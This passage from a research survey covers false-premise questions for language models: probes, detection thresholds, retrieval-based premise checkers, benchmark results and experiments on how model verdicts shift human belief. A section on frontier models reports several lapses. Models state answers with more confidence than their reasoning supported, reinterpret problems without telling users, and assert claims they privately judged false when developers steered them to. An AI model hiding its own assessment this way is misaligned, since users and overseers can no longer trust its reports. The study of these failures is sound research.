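The probe cut Llama's false alarms by three quarters, but the share of false premises the model missed rose from 26% to 58%. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but by the published rates, the share of challenges aimed at a premise that was actually false rose from about 56% to 75%. Both of those percentages depend on half the test questions having false premises.

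An objection to a false premise can also be wrong about what is false. Wagner had a separate program compare the objections with CREPE's reference corrections. When every question got the challenge prompt, the program accepted a correction from Llama on 47% of the false-premise questions and from Qwen on 61%. It accepted 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises. The program sometimes missed paraphrases, so the true rates are probably higher, but a fair number of these users would still have replaced one false belief with another.

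The 0% for the plain prompt may not be typical of these models, because it comes from the same few-word answers, which left little room to dispute a premise, and Wagner's detector counted only explicit denials.

### Moving the threshold and telling cases apart

Like the optimized Cancer-Myth prompts, the challenge prompt mostly lowered the model's threshold for objecting and did little to improve its ranking of questions by how doubtful they are. Under this prompt, d′ is about 0.5 for Llama and about −0.1 for Qwen. When the probe chooses the questions, d′ rises to about 0.9 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. Choosing fewer questions at random would not raise d′, so the probe added information about which premises to doubt that the prompt did not supply.

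Sometimes the threshold is the main problem, and then a simple fix works well. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems. Each asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements, and half did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Every gap was on the "yes" side of the threshold, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

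Villuri and colleagues used other problems to choose a new threshold, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82%. The examples hardly changed the ranking (0.880 without them, 0.893 with them), but they centered the scores on the threshold.

The ranking limits the accuracy that a better threshold can achieve. If the scores for each kind of question follow a bell curve and both curves are equally wide, the best possible accuracy on a balanced set is Φ(z/√2). Here Φ gives the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies below a point, and z is the point where that share equals the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.887 this gives 80%, close to the 81% that Villuri and colleagues measured. For 0.66, typical of the direct premise check on CREPE, it gives 61%, and for the best probe's 0.78 it gives 71%. No choice of threshold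 will make Wagner's models good at this task if they have only the signals in the table.

A threshold that works for one prompt may also fail for another. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, most of the differences in accuracy came from where the scores fell relative to the threshold, while the ranking stayed fairly stable. A developer who rewrites a premise checker's prompt would need to tune its threshold again.

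Villuri and colleagues also question how much a model knows that its outputs don't show. On the logic problems, a probe improved on the yes–no scores by 0.076 in the smallest model but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. The gap was larger when the task was to work out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, which the smallest model could only partly do. The yes–no scores reached 0.587 on that task, and the probe reached 0.704. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581).

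CREPE looks most like the short ant problems, in that the models have computed part of the answer and a probe recovers more of it than a direct question does. The zinc question may be more like the long problems. If the model never learned whether the journal retracted the trial, its activations can't contain the answer. A probe might still detect something relevant, such as how unusual it would be for a well-cited trial to be retracted. That could justify suspicion but would not refute the premise.

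### Separate limits on two kinds of error

Confidence and answerability detect different errors, so Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each. The model answers only if the question scores high enough on answerability and the answer scores high enough on confidence. In the main test on SelfAware, the model was allowed to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the answerable questions it would get wrong.

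Wagner set the thresholds on one group of questions and checked each limit by counting errors on another. If a system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, for example, its true error rate is very likely below 7%, because a system with a 7% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors in 41 tries. Llama-3.1-8B met both limits while answering 75% of the questions it would have got right. With a single threshold on confidence, it could answer only 31%. A single score that combined both signals did slightly better, at 81%, but a developer can't use it to set the two thresholds separately.

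These percentages come from very few questions. The final test for Llama contained only 16 questions that it answered correctly, so 75%, 31% and 81% are 12, 5 and 13 questions. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits, Llama met both limits in 68 of them and Gemma in 18. Stricter limits on wrong answers failed on every model, partly because there were too few questions to prove that a model met them.

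Real false premises made the trade-off much worse. Using the probe alone, Wagner limited the share of CREPE's false-premise questions that a model could answer to 15%. Four of the five models met this limit, but in the final test they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. An assistant that turned away at least three quarters of sound questions would be of little use, so a probe of this quality can't be the only basis for deciding which questions to answer. It makes more sense to use it to choose which premises to check.

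### Recognition that doesn't reach the answer

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether a model uses what its hidden state encodes about a premise, researchers have changed the activations and checked whether the answer changed. Wagner did not do this, but cites a study by Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) that did. They found a single direction for unanswerability in the hidden states of two open models, applied it to the SelfAware and CREPE datasets, and shifted the activations along it to make the models abstain.

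Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied why models answer impossible problems in mathematics and code. For example, models sometimes give the cotangent of −540° as 0, although it is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the hidden state separated impossible problems from solvable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.939. The models encoded the impossibility before writing anything, but often still gave an answer.

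Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. They found the two nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. They conclude that the signal exists but doesn't feed into the model's trained refusal mechanism. That result alone is not very surprising, since a harmful request and an undefined cotangent have little in common. A more telling comparison was between the recognition direction and the direction separating impossible problems the model challenged from those it answered. These overlapped only partly, with a cosine of about 0.4, so whether a model objects depends on more than whether its hidden state encodes the impossibility.

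Pushing the activations along the recognition direction made models object more, including to solvable problems. In one test on Mistral-7B, the strongest push led the model to treat as invalid about 35% of the solvable code problems it had previously handled normally. Like the challenge prompt, a constant push moves the threshold for objecting to every question, good or bad. To object selectively, a system has to read the signal for each question before acting on it.

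Impossible math problems are also a favorable case, because formal rules determine whether an answer exists and the model can apply them while reading the problem. A model can't tell from the wording of the zinc question whether the journal retracted the trial. Du and Hu separate false premises from structural impossibility for similar reasons, so their 0.939 doesn't show how well a model's hidden state would reflect a false premise about the world.

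*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that models sometimes go along with premises they have the knowledge to reject. The paper traced some false-premise errors to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. These heads disrupted the model's retrieval of stored facts. Constraining about 1% of the heads improved performance by nearly 20%.

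### Do frontier models behave the same way?

Wagner's models are small by current standards, and Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds at 70 billion parameters or more. The best evidence on larger commercial models comes from their developers. In November 2025, Anthropic published a false-premise test in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5. Like the study of political questions, the test compares answers to direct and loaded questions. For instance, Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it answers a direct question by denying that a certain scholar developed a framework called "feminist resonance", but goes along with a question that assumes the scholar did.

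A model that believes the framework is real both times is mistaken but not dishonest by this definition. Opus 4.5 had the lowest dishonesty rate of the models tested, and Anthropic considered the test nearly saturated. When Opus 4.5 declined one of these questions, it typically listed several possibilities: the framework might be real but obscure, too recent for the model to know about, or made up. This is close to a flag and suggests that a frontier model can express doubt without claiming a refutation. But like MultiHoax, the test has no sound questions, so it can't measure false alarms.

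Anthropic later made the test harder. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 80.0% on the new version, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

More recent evidence concerns confidence in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes automated summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. The clearest problem was that the model stated answers more confidently than its private reasoning supported. In one episode, it guessed the answer to a puzzle about a folded cube because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user it had worked out how the diagonals met. Most of the cases involved mathematics, and Anthropic calls their number surprising but gives no rate. People who tried the model before release, inside and outside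 the company, also complained of overconfident claims that it later took back.

The same review includes a pattern closer to the zinc question. When Opus 5 judged that a problem contained a typo, it sometimes reinterpreted the problem without telling the user about the discrepancy.

Better knowledge did not make Opus 5 more reserved. On a test of factual questions without web access, its accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a test called "Overconfidence", which measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. That result shows that the model can be careful when it has something to consult, but it is only weak evidence of how careful the model is when it answers from memory.

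Anthropic also looked for doubts that Opus 5 held internally but left out of its answers, using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. It repeatedly found that when the model made up facts, its activations represented them as made up. This resembles findings in smaller models, but it can't show how common the problem is, because the transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model and were chosen from those that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

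Newer models have not clearly improved on this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also more willing to assert claims it had identified as false in its reasoning, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, when a developer's instructions steered it toward them and it judged them low in harm. Following a developer's instruction differs from accepting a user's premise, but in both cases the answer conceals the model's assessment.

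So a confident answer, even from a frontier model, is clearly still poor evidence that the model has no doubts. But frontier models seem better than small ones at telling false premises from sound ones when asked to look for them. Gemini 3 Flash's results on Cancer-Myth, with the prompt that Wang and colleagues tuned on questions with false premises and questions with sound ones, correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, compared with 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B under Wagner's challenge prompt. The questions, prompts and grading all differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, Wagner's results for small models don't show that asking a frontier model about a premise is nearly useless.

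## Checking a premise when the evidence is incomplete

A model's internal signals can suggest which premises to check, but checking them requires evidence. Most systems extract the premises, retrieve evidence, judge each premise against it, and reply according to the verdicts. Wang and Blanco (2025) built a typical system in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*. GPT-4o listed the assumptions behind each question, 4.7 on average. The system then retrieved Wikipedia articles and kept up to ten sentences close in meaning to the question. A language model labeled each assumption true or false, and the question counted as sound only if every assumption was labeled true.

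Checking a premise against sources works well when a source contradicts it. For example, one question was when the San Andreas Fault last erupted. The system found sources stating that transform faults like this one don't destroy any of the Earth's rigid outer layer, and that most volcanic activity happens where that layer is being destroyed. A model can infer from this that the fault doesn't erupt.

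The zinc question is harder. A search might return the trial's abstract and two reviews that cite it, with no mention of a retraction. These pages neither support nor contradict the premise, but a judge with only two labels has to choose one, and the reply doesn't show that the label was a guess. In the version of this pipeline that Wang and colleagues tested, the final prompt either lists the false premises with an instruction to correct them or states that the question is valid, so neither prompt leads the model to flag a premise as uncertain.

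### Three verdicts

A judge therefore needs a third option. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and a list of trusted websites, and gave each claim one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence states the claim or directly implies it.
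- **Refuted:** the evidence states something that contradicts the claim.
- **Insufficient:** the evidence is silent on the claim or covers only part of it.

Under this rule, a source that doesn't address a claim never refutes it. For example, a page that dates a school's founding to 1850 refutes the claim that the school opened in 1920, but a page that says only that the school is in Paris and teaches art does not.

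For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the judge marked 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. Without the third verdict, the apparent error rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 32%, depending on how the judge classified claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted.

Models have trouble with this distinction even when the prompt spells it out. A human annotator who reviewed 33 Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. As a safeguard, the software changed "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation used phrases like "does not mention".

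Saeed and Razniewski's rule doesn't support their conclusion that the 30.5% reflects gaps in Wikipedia rather than mistakes by the model. Encyclopedias rarely record that an event didn't happen, so if GPT-5 mini falsely claimed that an engineer gave a lecture in Oslo, the engineer's Wikipedia article would just not mention one. The zinc question has the same problem, because few pages record that a journal has *not* retracted a paper. Invented events will nearly always get the verdict "insufficient", and so will many real ones.

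### How much silence tells a model

The prompt in *LLMpedia* includes the maxim "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." That is a good rule for assigning the label "refuted", but absence of evidence can still lower a claim's probability. If a search would probably have found any retraction, finding none makes a retraction less likely.

How much less likely depends on coverage, the chance that the model's memory or search would contain support for the premise if it were true. Suppose for now that a search never finds support for a false premise. It then comes back empty every time the premise is false, and a share 1 − coverage of the time when the premise is true. By Bayes' rule, an empty search multiplies the odds that the premise is false:

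odds after = odds before × 1 / (1 − coverage)

For the zinc question, we can start from the 13% base rate of false premises in real chatbot conversations. Among 1,000 questions like it, 130 would have a false premise and 870 a true one. With a coverage of 0.9, the search finds support for 783 of the true premises. It finds nothing for the other 87 or for the 130 false ones, so 130 of the 217 empty searches (about 60%) involve a false premise. With a coverage of 0.2, the search misses 696 true premises, and only 130 of the 826 empty searches (about 16%) involve a false one.

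| Coverage | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the premise is false, starting from 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 94% |

Even a fairly thorough search doesn't justify rejecting the premise. If a model searched a source that lists 90% of real retractions, found nothing, and told every such user "no journal retracted this trial", it would be wrong four times in ten. To be 95% sure, it would need a source that lists more than 99% of real retractions. Kaplan's course registers may have been that complete.

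Coverage varies a lot by subject. GPT-5 mini's articles began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and spread outward through links. Two links away, 92% of the sampled subjects had a Wikipedia article, and those articles supported 85% of the model's claims. Six links away, the figures were 51% and 56%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of claims that this method could support, which is about 78% at two links and 29% at six. If nearly all the claims were true, those figures would also be the method's coverage. Finding no support would then raise a 13% suspicion to 40% for the nearer subjects and to 17% for the more obscure ones.

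The formula assumes, among other things, that searches never find support for false premises, but a search about the zinc trial could turn up a retraction notice for a different zinc paper. If searches found such misleading support for 20% of false premises, the multiplier at a coverage of 0.9 would drop from 10 to 8, and the result from 60% to 54%. The 13% is also only a rough starting point, because it is the share of all questions that contain *any* false premise. People who ask why a paper was retracted may be more or less reliable than the average user.

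Repeated searches can also mislead. If a model's memory covers 50% of retractions and a search covers 80%, together they cover 90%, but only if their misses are independent. If the search finds every retraction in the model's memory, checking both is no better than searching alone.

A model could misjudge coverage if it knows the trial well and assumes that it would also know about a retraction, although the notice may have attracted much less attention than the trial. It will have almost no memory of a retraction published after its training data ends. A search can also fail unnoticed, for example because the notice is behind a paywall. Saeed and Razniewski found no usable evidence on their trusted sites for 28% of the sampled subjects that had no Wikipedia article.

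These mistakes matter most when coverage seems high. If a model estimates its coverage at 0.9 when it is 0.7, it will put the chance of a false premise at 60% instead of 33%. A developer could measure coverage by taking 100 known retractions of similar trials and counting how many the model recalls or finds.

### Four benchmarks, with sound questions included

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest test of premise checking so far. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on Cancer-Myth, CREPE, (QA)² and the single-step questions from Syn-QA². All four datasets include both questions with false premises and questions without them.

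Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers on two 1-to-5 scales. For false-premise questions, 1 means the model ignored or reinforced the premise, and 5 means it fully corrected it. For sound questions, 1 means the model disputed a true premise, and 5 means it answered normally. On a sample from three of the benchmarks, Gemini's scores were about as close to the consensus as those of three graduate students. The sample left out Cancer-Myth because grading it requires medical expertise, so nobody validated the grader on the benchmark where the methods differed most.

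The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash performed without external evidence. An answer counts as a correction, or as a normal answer, if it scored 4 or 5.

| Method | Cancer-Myth: false premises corrected / sound questions answered normally | CREPE: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 29% / 100% | 71% / 100% |
| Prompt to look for errors before answering | 54% / 73% | 59% / 96% |
| Yes-or-no check for a false assumption, then answer | 92% / 5% | 83% / 39% |
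| Extract premises and judge each one | 57% / 68% | 72% / 96% |
| Extract premises, then write guidance for the answer | 88% / 62% | 72% / 97% |
| Turn the question into a statement, then extract and judge | 84% / 58% | 70% / 97% |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 97% / 25% | 83% / 86% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% / 97% | 82% / 90% |

On Cancer-Myth, every method that corrected more false premises than a plain answer also reduced normal answers to sound questions, by 3 to 95 percentage points. Some methods therefore made a much better tradeoff than others. On CREPE, where Gemini already corrected 71% of false premises unprompted, the three methods that extract premises made little difference. On Syn-QA², extracting and judging premises raised corrections from 76% to 93% but lowered normal answers to sound questions from about 91% to 72%.

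Small models fared worse. On CREPE, extracting and judging premises raised Llama 3 8B's correction rate from 19% to 35%, but the share of sound questions it answered normally fell from 97% to 26%. Disabling the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues had linked to false-premise errors made little difference in most tests.

The most extreme result came from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Cancer-Myth's false-premise questions. The model then corrected 89% of the false premises in the test but also disputed all 100 of the sound questions. Because its sound training questions came from a different dataset, it may have learned only that questions about cancer contain false premises. When both kinds of training question came from CREPE, the model kept answering sound questions normally but corrected slightly fewer false premises than before.

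### Where the checking goes wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for the weak step by skipping extraction and giving the models ready-made premises to judge. On Cancer-Myth, with no external evidence, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 93% of false premises but also called about two thirds of the true premises false, judging only 32.8% of them correctly.

A "false" verdict is weak evidence that a premise is false. The judge gives it to 93% of false premises and 67% of true ones, so it multiplies the odds of falsehood by only about 1.4. That would raise a 13% probability that the premise is false to 17%. A "true" verdict is more useful and would lower the same probability to about 3%. The pipeline nevertheless acts on every "false" verdict as if it were a refutation.

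The authors conclude that the judge rejects premises it can't verify. Their prompt probably contributes to this, because it allows only the words "true" and "false" and doesn't specify what to do when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the premise. They didn't test a judge with "insufficient" as a third verdict, so it is unclear how many of the wrong rejections would have changed to it.

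Some of the true premises are also questionable. One of the authors wrote them by hand from Cancer-Myth's sound questions, without medical training. In one question, an oncologist has strongly recommended that a pregnant woman with breast cancer end her pregnancy. The annotated premise is that ending the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. As an account of what this doctor said, that is true, but as a general medical claim, a careful judge might well reject it. (The annotators recorded separately that the recommendation came from a doctor.)

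Syn-QA² avoids this problem because its premises come from a database of facts. Gemini accepted 74% of the true premises there, so the 32.8% probably understates how well it generally checks premises. But it still rejected about a quarter of the true premises.

### Retrieval, web search and reasoning

Gemini often accepted a smaller share of true premises when it had more evidence, although more evidence might be expected to help a judge that rejects what it can't verify. The table shows the share it accepted, without and with extra reasoning before the verdict. Gemini judged at least 92% of false premises correctly in every condition.

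| Evidence | Cancer-Myth, without / with reasoning | Syn-QA², without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% / 21.6% | 74.0% / 71.7% |
| Four retrieved passages | 26.7% / 17.2% | 67.7% / 53.0% |
| All available passages | 25.0% / 12.9% | 66.0% / 51.0% |
| Web search | 31.0% / 20.7% | 76.3% / 76.0% |

A likely explanation is that the passages didn't mention many of the premises. Gemini could accept a true premise from memory when it had no passages, but a passage that didn't mention the premise gave it a reason for doubt. Reasoning may have made this worse by giving the model more opportunity to find fault. Web search can look for pages about the specific premise, and it did better than the retrieved passages on both benchmarks, but it made little difference compared with no evidence.

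Retrieval helped the small models more, at least on Syn-QA². With four passages, all four accepted more true premises, and Gemma went from 9% to 43%. Small models know less, so they probably gain more from each relevant passage. On Cancer-Myth, only Llama clearly improved (22% to 42%), while Gemma, Qwen and OLMo got worse. When the small models received every available passage, they sometimes produced gibberish, probably because the text was too long.

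The effects on complete answers were also mixed. When Gemini answered CREPE questions with no special prompt, adding four passages lowered its correction rate from 71% to 52%, while web search left it at 71%. On Cancer-Myth, giving Gemini all the passages raised the rate from 29% to 43%.

Search helped most when the model was already too suspicious. With the prompt tuned only on false-premise questions, Gemini answered just 25% of Cancer-Myth's questions with sound premises normally. Web search raised that to 67%, while the share of false premises it corrected fell only from 97% to 91%. d′, which measures how well a system separates the two kinds of question, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. Search can help a suspicious model confirm true premises that it would otherwise dispute.

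The evidence in these experiments was limited. The passages came from links supplied with the benchmarks and from Wikipedia, and only Gemini could search the web. For Cancer-Myth, the passages came from each question's source pages and the Wikipedia article on the type of cancer. One question was about guide dogs for children with retinoblastoma, which that article may not cover. The results therefore show how a judge with two labels performs on patchy evidence, and a better search might help much more.

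### The score that favored plain answers

Wang and colleagues also estimated how each method would perform in ordinary use by giving the average score on false-premise questions a weight of 0.13 and the average score on sound questions a weight of 0.87. They report that plain answering scored best and the yes-or-no check scored worst.

This scoring strongly favors plain answering. A model that silently accepted every false premise and answered every sound question normally would score 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5, or 4.48 out of 5. A model that flagged every premise as uncertain would score 3. The weights reflect how common each kind of question is, but the scale penalizes disputing a true premise exactly as much as reinforcing a false one. An operator who considers silent acceptance more harmful would need a different score.

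The advantage can also disappear. For Gemini on Cancer-Myth, averaged over the evidence conditions, plain answers scored 2.39 on false-premise questions and 4.99 on sound ones, while the prompt tuned on both kinds scored 3.12 and 4.88. At a base rate of 13% false premises, both have a weighted score of 4.65, compared with about 3.1 for the prompt tuned only on false-premise questions. If false premises are more common in medical questions, as the authors expect, the prompt tuned on both kinds would have a higher weighted score than plain answers.

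### Studies that favor retrieval

Wang and Blanco found clearer benefits from retrieval when they gave GPT-4o retrieved evidence and asked whether each question contained a false assumption. Accuracy rose from 72% to 76% on (QA)² and from 74% to 84% on FalseQA. On CREPE, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 63 to 69. Evidence the model wrote itself reduced accuracy on (QA)² to 67%. With evidence that people had selected for each question, accuracy on (QA)² reached 86%, so much of the remaining difficulty was finding the right text. For example, one search for how to open a door in a house returned a passage about open-house events.

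These tests included sound questions, which made up half of (QA)² and FalseQA and three quarters of CREPE. But the main results combine both kinds of question in one figure, so they don't show whether retrieval helped systems catch more false premises, raise fewer false alarms, or both. In an analysis of the errors, false alarms made up 52.5% of the best system's errors on (QA)², 61.1% on CREPE and 87.5% on FalseQA. Combined with the accuracy figures, these shares imply that the system disputed roughly 25% to 30% of the sound questions on both (QA)² and FalseQA. If only 13% of questions had false premises, most of its objections would be wrong.

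*Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the two kinds of error separately. The system it describes rewrites a question as a simple relation, such as Nominated(film, award), and uses it to search a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs. If the retrieved facts seem to conflict with the question, the system adds a note that the question contains a false premise.

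In one test, GPT-4o-mini judged claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On its own, it caught 18.8% of false claims and accepted 98.5% of true ones. With plain retrieval, it caught 96.1% of false claims but accepted only 61.2% of true ones. When it also used the simplified relations, it caught 94.1% and accepted 83.7%. Between the first and last of these conditions, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.5, so retrieval with the relations made the model much better at telling true claims from false ones, as well as more willing to object. The comparison is approximate because the percentages fit two different samples, one of 100 claims with retrieval and one of 137 without it.

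The results on KG-FPQ, a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, look even stronger. The best version of the system caught 94% of false premises and accepted 99% of sound questions, compared with 44% and 73% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But the published figures suggest that the test had about 90 false-premise questions and only 15 sound ones, and a score of 99% isn't possible on 15 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same method caught 81% of false premises but accepted only 40% of sound questions.

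When a test has so few sound questions, anything that pushes a model toward "no" can look like an improvement. Qin and colleagues' system raised GPT-4o-mini's final-answer accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4%, but simply warning the model that each question might contain a false premise also gave 92.4%.

These datasets don't really test presuppositions, either. A typical KG-FPQ question is whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Lord of the Rings: The Return of the King*, which asks about the claim rather than assuming it. FEVER and a third dataset, CREAK, consist of statements.

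The results are probably strong mainly because the sources cover the true claims being tested. KG-FPQ's true questions come from the same kind of knowledge graph that the system searches, and FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia sentences. If a claim is true, its support is almost certainly there to find, so failing to find it is strong evidence that the claim is false. In one of the paper's examples, the system was asked whether *The Dark Knight* received a prize at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. It retrieved only the fact that the film had won at the 81st Academy Awards, and concluded that the premise was false. That fact doesn't refute the premise, since a film can win at both. The conclusion is reasonable only if the graph would have listed a Screen Actors Guild prize.

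The choice of source therefore matters as much as the method of checking. For the zinc question, a system should look at the journal's own page for the trial, where any retraction notice would almost certainly appear. Ten sentences from Wikipedia would probably not mention a retraction.

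## What silent acceptance and false alarms cost people

If the journal's page shows whether the zinc trial has been retracted, the model can report that. Otherwise the model has to reply without knowing, and any policy will leave some false premises unchallenged or dispute some true ones.

Both mistakes can do harm by changing what the user believes and, in turn, what the user does. Suppose a user choosing trials for a review of cold remedies asks why a zinc trial was retracted. If it was never retracted and the model explains the retraction anyway, the user may leave out sound evidence. If it was retracted and the model denies this, the user may include it in the review. Several experiments have measured how replies affect beliefs. There is less evidence on how those beliefs affect actions, and it comes mostly from what people say they would do.

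### False presuppositions in witnesses' memories

A presupposition can change what people believe even when nobody asserts it. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment by Loftus and Zanni in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident. Half then answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half answered the same questions with "the" in place of "a". "The broken headlight" presupposes that there was one. Students whose questions used "the" were more likely to report seeing an object, whether or not it had appeared in the film.

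The effect can last. Loftus showed 150 other students a video of an accident and asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", though the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the students whose question hadn't mentioned it.

The word "barn" alone may have caused this, so Loftus also compared questions that presupposed an object with questions that only asked about it. Some students got questions like "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", some got "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and a control group got neither. The film contained no school bus. Across five such items, the share who reported a week later that they had seen the missing object was 29.2% after a presupposition, 15.6% after a direct question and 8.4% in the control group.

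According to Loftus, people picture the scene to answer the question, add the barn to the picture, and later remember the picture. Someone who reads a model's explanation of why a journal retracted the zinc trial may do something similar. But the witnesses got their false premise from the questioner, while the person asking about the zinc trial supplies the premise and the model repeats it. The experiments show that people can come to remember a falsehood that a question presupposes, but they don't measure how much a model's reply strengthens a belief the user already holds.

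If a model restates a user's premise while answering, the repetition might make the premise seem more accurate to the user. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before, provided it is at least slightly plausible. The study didn't test whether this happens in a chat with a model.

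### Wrong and uncertain verdicts on headlines

The evidence on false alarms is more direct. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in December 2024) tested how a language model's verdicts affect belief in political news. The 2,159 participants matched the US population on age, gender, race, education and party. Each saw 40 real headlines, half true and half false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

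Within both groups, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, and some could click to see it. A fourth set saw fact checks written by humans. The assessments came from ChatGPT 3.5, which DeVerna has since called outdated, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two "unsure". It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true, four false and 13 "unsure". *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, counts every "unsure" as an error and so puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

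ChatGPT's assessments didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With human fact checks, it grew by 18 points. That comparison somewhat favors the human fact checks, because they gave a firm verdict on every headline and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data a year later.

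DeVerna and colleagues then split the results by verdict in an exploratory analysis. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19). When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, the share who believed it rose by 9.12 points (about 2 to 16). The first result rests on four headlines and the second on two, so both may reflect those particular headlines as much as the verdicts.

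People said they were more willing, by 9.77 points, to share the two false headlines on which ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain. False alarms, where ChatGPT labeled true headlines false, changed people's beliefs, but the study reports no significant drop in their willingness to share those headlines.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's assessments were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly called false. The assessments probably didn't cause this, since those people may already have believed the headlines and wanted confirmation. The result suggests that people who consult a model about a claim can differ from those who don't, and that some of them ignore a correct answer.

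A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a more capable model. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot based on GPT 5.1 with web search, and rated it again. The chatbot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, which was right 80% to 91% of the time. The researchers gave the chatbots a left- or right-wing slant, but this made little difference to the results.

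The table compares the two studies. For GPT 5.1, it gives the average change in trust in each experiment.

| Headline and verdict | ChatGPT 3.5: change in share believing | GPT 5.1: change in trust, first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | no significant change reported | +0.93 / +1.09 |
| True, called false | −12.75 points | −0.96 / −1.02 |
| True, unsure or unverifiable | no significant change reported | −0.63 / +0.19 |
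| False, called false | no significant change reported | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| False, called true | no such headlines | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| False, unsure or unverifiable | +9.12 points | −0.49 / −0.66 |

In both studies, people believed a true headline less after a model wrongly labeled it false. With GPT 5.1, these false alarms lowered trust at least as much as correct "false" verdicts did, so people showed no sign of telling the two apart. The drop was slightly larger for true headlines, perhaps because people trusted them more to begin with.

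The closest case here to silent acceptance is when GPT 5.1 labeled false headlines as true. People's trust in those headlines rose, but less than half as much as their trust in true headlines with the same label. People seem to have partly resisted the wrong label. They might resist silent acceptance less, because it gives them no label to question.

The studies found opposite effects when a model expressed uncertainty about false headlines. Belief in the headlines rose when ChatGPT 3.5 expressed uncertainty and fell when GPT 5.1 called them unverifiable. The difference may be due to wording, since the older model's replies often began with "It is possible that". It may also be because GPT 5.1 had searched the web, and finding no support after a search is better evidence against a claim than not remembering it. The results for true headlines are also mixed, so these studies don't establish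 whether flagging a true premise is harmless.

The newer study has its own weaknesses. The researchers didn't choose which headlines got wrong verdicts, so those headlines may have been unusual. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, which would have shown how much ratings drift on their own.

### What people infer from a missing warning

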